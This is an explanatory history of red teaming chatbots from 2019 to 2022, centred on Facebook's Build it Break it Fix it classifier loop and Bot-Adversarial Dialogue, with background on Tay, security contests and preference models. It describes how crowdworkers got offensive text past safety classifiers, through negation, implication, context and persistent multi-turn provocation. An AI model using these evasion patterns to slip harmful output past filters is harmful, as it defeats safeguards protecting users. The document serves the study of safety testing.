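# Parallel development of red teaming for dialogue models, 2019 to 2022

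## Chatbots, offensive language and adversarial testing before 2019

A dialogue model, commonly called a chatbot, is a language model that has been trained or given a written prompt to hold a conversation. Red teaming such a model means deliberately attacking it, by hand or by machine, to find harmful behaviour before others do. Between 2019 and 2022, three industrial laboratories developed ways to do this and to use the results to make their models safer: Facebook AI Research, the research arm of the company now called Meta; DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google; and Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees.

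Facebook was first, in 2019, when it had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) write offensive messages that an automatic filter would miss. In 2020 it had crowdworkers provoke chatbots directly, and it kept the conversations as a dataset called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD). In February 2022 DeepMind published a method in which one language model writes messages meant to provoke another. Later that year Anthropic released a large collection of attacks by human red teamers, and in September DeepMind described how people had tried to make its chatbot Sparrow break its rules one at a time. The five projects are similar partly because some borrowed from others, though some of the similarities may have arisen independently.

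### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write a reply, a program feeds the model the conversation so far, picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

Developers can build a chatbot by training a model for conversation or by prompting it. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) used training. Their main model, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), learned first from 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion and then from much smaller sets of crowdsourced conversations meant to teach skills such as empathy. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a prompted chatbot. Its makers had put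 a hand-written passage before the dialogue, and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, continued the text.

How a model picks tokens matters for testing. Facebook's model used beam search, which kept the ten most promising partial replies and involved no chance, so the same conversation always got the same reply. DeepMind's model drew tokens at random from the most likely ones, which together held 80% of the probability. Such a model may answer a question harmlessly in one test and offensively in the next, so testers can only estimate how often it will give an offensive answer.

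Dialogue models learn insults and slurs from the human conversations they are trained on. Xu and colleagues add that their models often copy what the other speaker has just written, which makes it easy for a hostile user to elicit offensive replies.

### Safety classifiers and F1

The usual defence was a safety classifier, a second model that predicts whether an utterance is offensive or otherwise unsafe. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) built theirs from BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. They added one layer on top to label text as safe or offensive, and trained the whole network on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of which were labelled as toxic in some way.

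In the standard setup that Xu and colleagues describe, a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If either looks unsafe, the chatbot gives a stock answer or changes the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. The classifier has to catch abuse without flagging so much that it ruins the conversation.

F1 combines both kinds of error in one number. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 utterances, 100 of them offensive. If a classifier flags 80 utterances and 60 of those are offensive, its precision, the share of flagged utterances that are offensive, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of offensive utterances that it flags, is 60/100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60), or about 67. The harmonic mean stays near the lower figure, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of only about 18, with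 100% recall but 10% precision.

The same classifier labels 94% of the utterances correctly, which means little because a classifier that never flagged anything would get 90%. Dinan and colleagues therefore prefer F1 on the offensive class. When F1 is averaged over both classes, weighted by how common each is, their BERT classifier scores 96.7 and a far simpler one that averages word vectors scores 94.8. The gap is much wider on the offensive class alone, where they score 83.4 and 71.4.

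F1 also depends on the proportion of offensive utterances in the test set. If 400 of the 1,000 utterances had been offensive, and the classifier had made each kind of error at the same rate as before, its F1 would have been about 73 instead of 67. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

### Learning from people's choices

A classifier judges one utterance against a fixed standard, while a preference model, also called a reward model, learns from people's choices between replies. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes raters seeing two replies and picking the one they like better. The model gives each reply a score, and training adjusts the scores until the difference between them predicts which reply people chose. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer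 reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores 1 higher. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the highest-scoring reply in a bad set may still be harmful. The raters' instructions also matter a great deal, since a model trained on choices of the more helpful reply may give high scores to replies that help with things nobody should help with.

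Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes a reply, the preference model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. After many thousands of rounds, the chatbot can start producing odd text that scores well, because the preference model only approximates what people want. Developers usually counter this by subtracting a penalty that grows as the chatbot's token probabilities move away from their starting values. Perez and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to the model that generated their attacks, to stop it from repeating one successful question.

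In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several replies, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The chatbot's parameters don't change. Suppose one draft in five is harmful, the drafts vary independently, and the preference model always ranks a harmless draft above a harmful one. With four drafts, the user sees a harmful reply only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 625 times. Real gains are smaller, because preference models make mistakes and some questions lead to a bad reply nearly every time. The method also takes four times the computation for every reply, whereas RLHF requires extra computation only once, during training.

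### Tay

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was an experiment by the company's research arm and its Bing search unit, meant to pick up habits of speech from the people who talked to it. Some of them deliberately fed it abuse. Many of the worst tweets repeated what users had told Tay to say, but Tay generated others itself. Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in a blog post, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

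Lee wrote that Microsoft had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot, and that a coordinated group had then exploited a vulnerability. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) did not accept this as an excuse. They argued that software that changes in response to its users always has such a vulnerability, so its developers should expect trouble even when they cannot say what kind. They also thought that staff could have kept the offensive tweets from the public by checking Tay's output during the first day.

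Researchers at Facebook and DeepMind both later cited Tay as a motive for their work, but the DeepMind paper gave it more prominence. Dinan and colleagues at Facebook start with trolls on public forums and people who look for gaps in offensive-language detectors, then add Tay as a case in which users force a text generator to produce abuse. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind use Lee's admission of "a critical oversight for this specific attack" as their epigraph and Tay as their first example of harm. They propose machine-written tests as a way to reduce the number of such oversights.

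Tay was meant to keep learning from its users, whereas the chatbots in these projects stop changing when training ends, so a hostile user can steer one conversation but cannot teach the model anything. Tay is still relevant because ordinary testing missed what hostile users found within a day. The fact that both groups mention Tay is very weak evidence that DeepMind followed Facebook's lead. The story had been widely reported, and the groups cite different sources for it. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Wolf and co-authors, while Perez and colleagues cite Lee's post.

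### Build it, break it, fix it

Computer security already had ways to reward people for attacking software. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest that rewards teams both for writing secure software and for breaking it. The contest has three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first build a program to a published specification, such as a pair of programs simulating a bank and its cash machine. Breaking teams then get the source code, look for defects and submit a test case for each one. For an ordinary error, an automatic judge runs the test on both the submission and a reference program, and accepts it only if the submission fails and the reference passes. A security hole is worth four times as much as an ordinary error, and teams that report the same defect share the points, which encourages them to look for defects that others have missed.

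The fixing phase was meant to establish how many separate defects lay behind the reported failures. Builders won back points by showing that a single fix resolved several failures. In the spring 2015 contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases. The automatic judge rejected 15,314, and builders addressed 2,252 of the remainder with 375 fixes. Teams with no chance of a prize sometimes fixed nothing. Across the three contests that year, which involved 116 teams, the breakers who found the most security bugs tended to be those who had also built a working program.

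*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) brought the format to natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to handle human language. NLP researchers mostly tested systems on data similar to the training data, which hid failures on anything rare. Ettinger and colleagues also remarked that users would attack any released system for fun. Their shared task, a contest in which research groups work on the same problem, had building, breaking and scoring phases but no fixing phase.

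Most entrants worked on sentiment analysis, in which a system decides whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. A breaker made a small change to a real sentence, and the resulting minimal pair counted as a break if the system got one version right and the other wrong. In the organisers' example, a reviewer who loves a film becomes one who is mad for it. The opinion is the same, but a crude system may interpret "mad" as a complaint.

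Six sentiment systems each broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. A breaker team's score was the share of its pairs that broke a system, multiplied by that system's ordinary accuracy and averaged over all six. The two teams that used a variety of linguistic tricks scored highest, at 31.2 and 28.7. A team from Melbourne generated its pairs with a program that used reinforcement learning to find the words to change, and people checked the grammar and labels. It scored 19.3 overall but matched the two leading teams against one of the systems. Researchers had therefore used reinforcement learning to attack a language system more than four years before DeepMind's paper, though that system only classified film reviews.

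The organisers doubted some of the breakers' labels and wanted outsiders to check them next time. The same doubt applies to any scheme in which the attacker also decides whether the attack worked. Dinan and colleagues name both contests as the source of their method, in which "fixing" means retraining the model.

### Red teaming

The other practice is military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it from the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century to the simulations that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran for the US government during the Cold War. RAND was playing what it called the Cold War Game by the mid-1950s, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). The name "red team" seems to be slightly newer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates its formal use by the US military to as early as the 1960s, when the red team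 modelled Soviet behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the members of a red team came from one's own forces and had orders to act as the enemy and probe for weak spots. In a contest, by contrast, the breakers are outsiders trying to score points.

The term then moved into computer security, and from there people began to apply it to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggests that red teaming AI systems would be generally beneficial, and asks what skills it takes to undermine one. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Brundage, Avin and 57 colleagues formally recommend that organisations developing AI run red team exercises and share their tools and best practices. They define such an exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation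 or a technical system. They argue that developers often fail to foresee how their systems will go wrong, and that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. They also raise the idea of a professional community of red teamers across companies, but warn that its members might all end up attacking in the same way.

The recommendation deals mainly with security and misuse and hardly touches on offensive chatbots, so it could have given the later projects a name and a general attitude but not a method. Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, were among the authors, and both later worked at Anthropic. According to a footnote, AI developers had been in touch with one another during 2019 to assess the relative risks of different language models. Ideas could therefore pass between laboratories without being cited.

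Resemblance is weak evidence that one project influenced another, since anyone who remembered Tay might think of hiring people to attack a chatbot. Which design features did later projects inherit from earlier ones, as shown by reused data, a stated debt or shared authors? Which did they converge on independently? How much can publication dates prove about either, when the work behind a paper may have begun a year or more before it was made public?

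## Facebook's human attacks on a safety classifier, 2019

Dinan and colleagues published Facebook's first project in August 2019. They wanted a safety classifier that would still catch offensive messages when people deliberately tried to get them past it. They adapted the build, break and fix contests into a routine for improving a single classifier, with crowdworkers trying to break it.

### How the loop worked

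The loop began with the BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, which Dinan and colleagues call A0. A crowdworker typed a message, and A0 immediately labelled it safe or offensive. Workers earned a point for each message that A0 labelled safe but they considered offensive, meaning unsuitable for a friendly chat with a stranger online. They could earn up to five points in a session and had two tries at each, so they could learn about the classifier's weaknesses from a failed attempt. Half the time, the interface also suggested a topic, such as Gouda cheese or bowling, to keep the messages varied.

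Once workers had produced 1,000 messages that got past A0, the researchers set some aside for testing and trained a new classifier, A1, on the rest and the Wikipedia comments. Workers then attacked A1, and the researchers used another 1,000 successful messages to develop A2. They developed A3 in the same way after a third round, against A2. The training data for each new classifier included messages from every round so far.

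From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both A0 and the newest classifier. The paper gives no reason for this rule, but a plausible one is that retraining can make a classifier forget, so A1 might miss a crude insult that A0 would have caught. Without the rule, workers could have earned points by finding such lapses, and the new data would have repeated what the Wikipedia comments already covered. The rule made little difference, because fewer than 1% of messages in the second and third rounds fooled the newest classifier but not A0.

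The rule also did not require third-round messages to fool A1. A1 caught 22 of the 100 third-round attacks kept for testing, all of which had fooled A2. Retraining had apparently lost some of what the classifier learned in the first round.

The loop closely resembles Mechanical Turker Descent, a method from an earlier Facebook project that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering the Dungeon*. The method is named after Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In each of five rounds, 30 workers taught virtual dragons to follow written commands in a text adventure game. The researchers trained a separate model on each worker's examples, scored it on the other workers' examples and paid a bonus to the workers whose models did best. They then pooled all the examples for the next round. While writing, workers could see whether the current model already got an example right.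 Models trained this way carried out 42% of the test commands correctly, compared with 33% for models trained on examples bought at a flat rate for the same total cost.

Dinan and colleagues describe their method as closely connected to the dragon game, and Jason Weston was an author of both papers. They kept the rounds, the pooled data and the live feedback, but dropped the competition between workers and gave the points no cash value. The incentives also differed, because a dragon trainer who wrote needlessly hard examples would mostly hurt their own model, whereas a Facebook attacker gained from any message that got past the classifier, however strange. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* that the 2019 project built on the dragon game. That claim is slightly stronger than Dinan and colleagues' own, since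 they named the contests as their inspiration.

### The attackers' scores

Workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. About 74% of individual messages succeeded in the first round, 31% in the second and 18% in the third.

The retraining clearly helped. A2 caught 81% of the messages that workers submitted in the third round, while A0 caught only 17% of the same messages. Scores are therefore unlikely to have fallen because the later workers were less skilled or less interested.

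In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct check on a different task, deciding whether a passage supports a statement. Over 20 rounds, workers fooled a regularly retrained model less and less often, but their success against a model that never changed stayed roughly constant.

The scores don't establish that the new training data had to be adversarial. Nobody attacked a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages, which might also have made live attacks harder. Dinan and colleagues tested that classifier only on stored messages.

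Researchers still use attackers' success as a measure of robustness. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers tried to make language models violate the priority order of their instructions. They succeeded in 36% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 12% against a retrained version, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained one. The same pool of workers attacked both models, so this comparison has fewer confounding factors than one between successive rounds.

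### Adversarial and ordinary training data

For comparison, Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who were not trying to get past a classifier. They call this the standard set. The classifier S3 was trained on all three of its 1,000-message portions. They added nine safe utterances for every offensive message in both the standard and adversarial sets, taken from recorded small talk between pairs of people. The two test sets each had 300 offensive messages and 2,700 safe ones.

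The F1 scores on the offensive class were as follows.

| Test set | A0 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
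| Adversarial, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The zeros follow from how the researchers collected the data. A message entered the second-round set only if A0 and A1 had both marked it safe, so neither could catch any of the offensive messages in that set. For the same reason, A0 scores zero in every round and A2 scores zero in the third. A0 did catch some attacks, about a quarter of the messages that workers tried in the first round.

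Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that anyone can build a test set on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model makes some mistakes, and that similar models will probably do badly on it too. Absolute scores on such a set therefore indicate very little about ability. Bowman treats comparisons between models as a largely separate question, but some of those are also distorted here. A2 necessarily scores zero in the third round, which exaggerates the improvement from A2 to A3 over all rounds.

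The comparison between A3 and S3 is fairer, because workers had not used either classifier to select these messages. A3 caught 195 of the 300 attacks and S3 caught 86, but A3 also wrongly flagged 82 of the 2,700 safe utterances, while S3 flagged 26. Some of A3's advantage may therefore come from flagging more messages overall, and the paper does not compare the two at an equal rate of false alarms. A3 had also been trained on attacks of the same kind as those in the test. Even so, S3's drop from 68.6 in the first round to 13.7 in the third is good evidence that training on ordinary offensive messages had not prepared it for determined attackers.

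The labels have a weakness. Two crowdworkers reviewed every safe utterance, but the paper describes no such review of each offensive message. Dinan and colleagues say only that they found the messages clearly offensive.

### How the language changed

Attackers mostly avoided swearing. Dinan and colleagues found words from a list of common obscenities in 18.2% of the standard messages, but in only 2.6% of first-round adversarial messages and 1.2% of third-round ones. The word "not" became more common, appearing in 2.8% of standard messages, 5.8% of first-round attacks and 9.8% of third-round attacks. Classifiers were already known to struggle with negation, and the workers evidently found this weakness on their own.

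Annotators labelled 100 standard messages and 100 first-round attacks without knowing which were which. They found figurative language in 19% of the attacks and 11% of the standard messages. Understanding the offence required knowledge of the world in 14% of the attacks and 8% of the standard messages. With only 100 messages in each sample, these differences could easily be due to chance. The difference in subject was much larger, with bullying making up 60% of the standard messages but only 28% of the attacks.

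These attacks are useful as training data because a word list would miss most of them. Detecting them requires interpreting the whole sentence, which A0 had evidently not learned to do reliably from the Wikipedia comments.

### The cost on ordinary comments

The adversarial training made the classifier worse at its original task because it flagged more harmless comments. F1 on the Wikipedia test fell from 83.3 for A0 to 78.0 for A3, while S3 lost only about a point. For every 1,000 offensive comments in the test, A0 caught about 815 and wrongly flagged about 140 harmless ones. A3 caught about 861 but wrongly flagged about 346.

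The scoring rule probably contributed to this. Workers earned points for offensive messages that the classifier missed but nothing for harmless messages that it wrongly flagged. The safe examples were ordinary small talk, so they gave the classifier little training on harmless sentences that look offensive.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used a similar loop for hate speech and collected difficult examples of both hateful and harmless text. Their annotators sometimes changed a hateful sentence just enough to make it harmless, and nearly half of the roughly 41,000 entries were not hateful. Over four rounds, the model's accuracy on a separate set of hate-detection tests rose from 60% to 95%.

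Experiments on other language tasks suggest that training on adversarial data, at least in small amounts, often helps on adversarial tests but hurts on others. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a question-answering model or with no model present. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on 12 other varied datasets. In the 20-round experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, on a test that experts had written without trying to fool any model. Three rounds may have been too few for Facebook's classifier to benefit more widely, though detecting offensive language is a different task.

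A better starting model also helped. Xu and colleagues trained a newer classifier on Reddit discussions and then on the same three kinds of data. It scored 85.0 on the Wikipedia test and 80.4 on the adversarial one. They did not report a version trained on the Wikipedia comments alone, so the adversarial data may still have lowered its Wikipedia score.

### Attacks in the middle of a conversation

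In the last stage, workers saw part of a recorded chat between two people and had to write an offensive next reply that both A0 and A3 would classify as safe. The average score rose to 2.89. Context made the attacks easier because a reply can suggest something offensive without stating it. A few words of encouragement are harmless alone, but cruel as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. A3 was poorly prepared for such replies because it had been trained only on single messages. The replies were shorter, averaging 7.8 tokens compared with 9.3 in the third round.

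The paper's appendix gives 76.8% as the share of replies in this stage that passed both classifiers, which looks wrong. With two independent tries for each point, that rate would produce an average score of about 4.7, but the reported average is 2.89. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the reported score for each of the first three rounds. A score of 2.89 would correspond to a pass rate of about 35%, which is still well above the third round's 18%, so either rate supports the finding that context helped attackers.

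Workers produced 3,000 of these replies, and Dinan and colleagues trained new classifiers on them with and without the preceding conversation. The best was a version of BERT that also received a signal marking which words belonged to the final reply. It scored 66.4 with the conversation and 59.0 without it. A far simpler classifier, which averages word vectors, fell from 37.1 to 23.6 when it had the conversation, probably because averaging mixed the reply with everything before it.

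Dinan and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that offensive language in a conversation "critically depends" on context. A classifier that saw only the reply achieved most of the performance of one that also saw the context. Its score of 59.0 may itself be inflated, because the safe replies came from people making small talk and the offensive ones from people trying to beat a classifier, so it could have picked up differences in style unrelated to offence. Context did help, but many researchers still leave it out. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that 19 of the 22 researchers interviewed about their red teaming focused on single exchanges.

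### The missing chatbot

The workers in this project wrote all the offensive messages themselves rather than provoking a chatbot into producing them, and the conversations they continued were between people. The classifier could screen a chatbot's replies, but its training data included no examples of a chatbot responding badly to provocation. When Xu and colleagues later tested the conversational version on exchanges between people and chatbots, its F1 was only 48.3.

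Dinan and colleagues released the adversarial messages sorted by round, the standard set, the conversational replies and two trained classifiers, so other laboratories could reuse them. In their conclusion, they proposed testing whether the same loop could make text-generating models safe, which Facebook tried with its own chatbots in 2020.

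## Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, 2020 to 2021

In October 2020 Facebook published the project that Dinan and colleagues had proposed, in which workers attacked chatbots instead of a classifier. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, by Xu and colleagues, describes it along with several other safety methods. In June 2021 Xu, Ju and colleagues presented a shorter account with some added tests, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, at a computational linguistics conference.

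Each worker talked with a chatbot and tried to provoke an offensive reply. A polite question could be enough. The resulting data included chatbot replies, which the 2019 data lacked. It also recorded how people talk to machines, which differs from how they talk to each other. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with Cleverbot, a public chatbot, as with another person.

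BAD built on the 2019 project. Emily Dinan and Jason Weston co-wrote both papers, the new classifiers were trained partly on the 2019 messages, and Xu and colleagues call their approach "similar in spirit" to the earlier one.

### Collecting the conversations

Each conversation was meant to have 14 messages, alternating between the worker, who spoke first, and the chatbot. The instructions asked workers to talk naturally while goading the chatbot into saying something unsafe. After each reply, the worker guessed how much of the population would consider it unsafe: nearly nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or at least half. Only "nearly nobody" counted as safe. These bins would let a developer set a stricter or looser standard later, though Xu and colleagues only distinguished safe from unsafe.

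Three other workers then checked every message for hate speech, personal attacks, profanity or other offensive content. These workers had to pass a test of at least ten questions, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70%. A chatbot's reply counted as unsafe if at least half of its raters judged it unsafe, with the attacker counted as one of the raters. It also counted as unsafe if the attacker alone put it in the top rating category.

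Xu and colleagues gave the attacker this extra weight because a participant usually follows a conversation more closely than a later reader does. That is reasonable, but the attacker's job was to obtain unsafe replies, which raises the same doubt as letting breakers label their own successes. The raters also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Other datasets of offensive language have similar figures, but at that level many labels are matters of opinion, and no classifier could match all of them.

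The finished dataset has 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. So roughly a quarter of the chatbots' messages and more than half of the workers' messages were offensive. Workers got at least one offensive reply in 79% of the conversations.

Offensive messages were the more effective tactic, drawing offensive replies from the chatbots about a third of the time, compared with only 12.9% for safe messages. Workers used hate speech and offensive remarks without profanity more often than personal attacks or swearing, much as attackers in 2019 had moved away from obvious insults.

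The workers attacked ten chatbots. The main one was BlenderBot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter model, which they tested both without protection and with various safety methods added. Its replies were offensive 29.4% of the time without protection and 9.9% of the time when a recent classifier screened them. A smaller model that the researchers had set to a hostile style gave offensive replies 89.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the chatbots by these rates, because the workers' skill and experience varied over the collection period.

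### What made attackers succeed

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to find out what helped attackers, accounting for which chatbot the worker was attacking. A logistic regression estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the odds of an outcome (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) while holding the others fixed.

Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot, which existing classifiers caught easily, so the conversations added little to the training data. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote new instructions that suggested open questions about sensitive subjects. With these instructions, the odds that a worker's own message was offensive fell by about 30%. The attackers' odds of calling a chatbot's reply unsafe doubled, while the independent checkers' odds of doing so rose by about 21%.

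The gap between those last two figures may mean that the new questions drew out subtle offences that only a participant would notice, or that they made attackers quicker to call a reply unsafe. The checkers' figure is the safer estimate of how much the instructions helped. But the papers don't describe assigning the instructions at random, so even that estimate depends on the regression having accounted for everything else that changed.

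Each additional message in a conversation also raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%. The chatbot's seventh and last reply came twelve messages after its first, so the odds of it being unsafe were about 5.4 times as high. A chatbot with a 10% chance of giving an unsafe first reply would have a 37% chance by its seventh.

Xu and colleagues believe that workers were learning the weaknesses of the chatbot they were talking to. They may be right, but the workers' own messages also became more offensive as conversations went on, and chatbots responded worse to offensive messages. Either way, a test that stops after one exchange would miss much of what a persistent user could provoke.

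Workers improved slightly with practice, and each completed task raised their odds of getting an unsafe reply by about 4%. There was also self-selection, as workers who went on to complete more tasks were already better on their first. Their odds of getting an unsafe reply on that first task were about 10% higher for each task they later completed.

Xu and colleagues see letting people repeat the task as an advantage because it fills the dataset with the work of good attackers. It could also make the attacks less varied if a small group of enthusiasts supplies a large share of them and reuses the same tricks. The papers don't examine that possibility.

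### A classifier trained on BAD

The researchers trained a new classifier on 5,080 of the conversations, together with the Wikipedia comments and the 2019 messages. They set aside 191 conversations for testing. The F1 scores on offensive messages were as follows.

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Standard, 2019 | Adversarial, 2019 | BAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 conversational classifier | 81.2 | 89.0 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
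| Newer classifier, no BAD data | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Larger one, with machine-labelled chat added | 83.1 | 94.8 | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Trained on BAD, single messages | 83.3 | 93.5 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Trained on BAD, with context | 83.3 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

Offensive messages make up 36% of the BAD test, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 53. The 2019 classifier scored below that, and the best classifier trained without BAD data scored only about eight points above it. Adding BAD to the training data barely lowered scores on the older tests.

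Xu and colleagues point out that the BAD-trained classifier was the only one trained on data like the test set. Its training and test conversations came from the same task and the same chatbots, and were labelled under the same rules. This is a serious caveat to its 19-point lead, some of which must come from that similarity as well as from a better ability to recognise offensive chatbot messages.

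They also argue that the adversarial collection mattered more than the context, because a version trained on single messages still scored 78.3. But those messages came from the same conversations, so both versions had the advantage of training on data similar to the test set. The comparison measures only the effect of context, which is small. Measuring the benefit of adversarial collection would have required a similar set of friendly conversations with the same chatbots, labelled in the same way.

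Most of the benefit of context came from the immediately preceding message. On the validation set, a classifier scored 76.6 when given only the message to classify, 80.0 when also given the preceding message, and 80.6 when given the three preceding messages.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), mainly at Tsinghua University, independently tested the BAD-trained classifier in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. They assembled about 11,000 replies, mostly from Reddit, that were inoffensive in isolation and could be unsafe only because of their context, such as a reply that agrees with someone's abuse. On the unsafe replies, the BAD-trained classifier had an F1 of 61.8, compared with 55.9 for the 2019 classifier and 48.1 for random labels.

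The classifier had therefore learned something from BAD that carried over to new data, but its lead over the 2019 classifier shrank from 32 points to 6. The definitions of unsafe also differed, which probably lowered the scores, as Sun and colleagues counted medical advice from an unqualified chatbot as unsafe. Their own classifier scored 84.7, but it had the same advantage of training on data similar to the test data.

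### Screening a chatbot's replies

Xu and colleagues used a classifier to screen both speakers' messages in BlenderBot's conversations, a usual arrangement that they call a two-stage model. When the classifier flagged either message as unsafe, the system proposed a random safe topic. The proposal became part of the conversation, so BlenderBot could continue from it.

To compare systems fairly, Xu and colleagues turned some of the attacks into a fixed test. They took 180 conversations, 30 from each of six chatbots, cut them short and had every system write the next reply. They evaluated only this reply, which three people judged. Because every system faced the same conversations, differences in the attackers' skill did not affect the comparison.

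The 2021 paper added 180 comments from the Wikipedia data that were not written to provoke a chatbot. The table shows the share of safe replies on both tests, the share of judges who preferred each system to the bare BlenderBot, and how often each system changed the subject in ordinary conversation.

| System | Safe, adversarial test | Safe, Wikipedia comments | Preferred to bare BlenderBot | Changed the subject in ordinary chat |
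|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare BlenderBot | 55.0% | 67.8% | – | – |
| With 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 98.3% | 55% | 4.9% |
| With newer classifier | 87.2% | 98.3% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With BAD-trained classifier | 94.4% | 97.8% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Baked-in safety, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 99.4% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in safety, from scratch | 68.3% | 100.0% | 45% | 0.0% |

On its own, BlenderBot gave an unsafe reply almost half the time on the adversarial test. With the BAD-trained classifier added, only 10 of 180 replies were unsafe. The number of replies that the judges thought at least half the population would find unsafe fell from 22 to one.

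The comparison with the newer classifier is less reliable. The system using that classifier gave 23 unsafe replies, 13 more than the BAD-trained system, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it was one of the six chatbots whose conversations made up the test. Workers had therefore aimed 30 of the 180 conversations at its particular weaknesses, and another 30 at a system with a closely related classifier. They had aimed none at the BAD-trained system, which didn't exist yet, so its true advantage may be smaller than seven percentage points.

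The papers also do not report a new round of live attacks on the finished system, like the rounds against each retrained classifier in 2019. The 94.4% score measures how well the system withstands stored attacks on other chatbots. Determined people who could adapt their attacks to this system would probably have succeeded more often.

Some of the remaining failures began with innocent-looking questions, such as one asking the chatbot to judge a country. In that case, the classifier let BlenderBot's unsafe answer through unchanged. Xu and colleagues ask whether a failure rate of 5.6% under attack is acceptable, but do not answer. If each of seven replies in a hostile conversation independently had a 5.6% chance of being unsafe, about a third of such conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply.

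### Baked-in safety

Developers of two-stage systems must distribute and run two models, and anyone who downloads an open chatbot can remove the classifier. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to build safe behaviour into the chatbot itself, a method they call baked-in safety.

Baked-in safety changes the chatbot's training data. A classifier checks the training examples, and wherever the last message or the reply to it looks unsafe, the researchers keep the message but replace the reply with a change of subject. The chatbot then trains as usual and needs no classifier when people use it. The offensive messages stay in the data because a chatbot trained only on polite conversation has no examples of how to respond to an insult, and may copy it.

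A setting controls how often training draws on the altered examples. In trials with a 400-million-parameter model, the first version changed the subject far too often. After the researchers adjusted the mixture in the last stage of training, an automatic classifier flagged 0.2% of the model's replies to Reddit threads, compared with 6.8% for a model trained on filtered data. The two models' replies were about equally similar to human replies.

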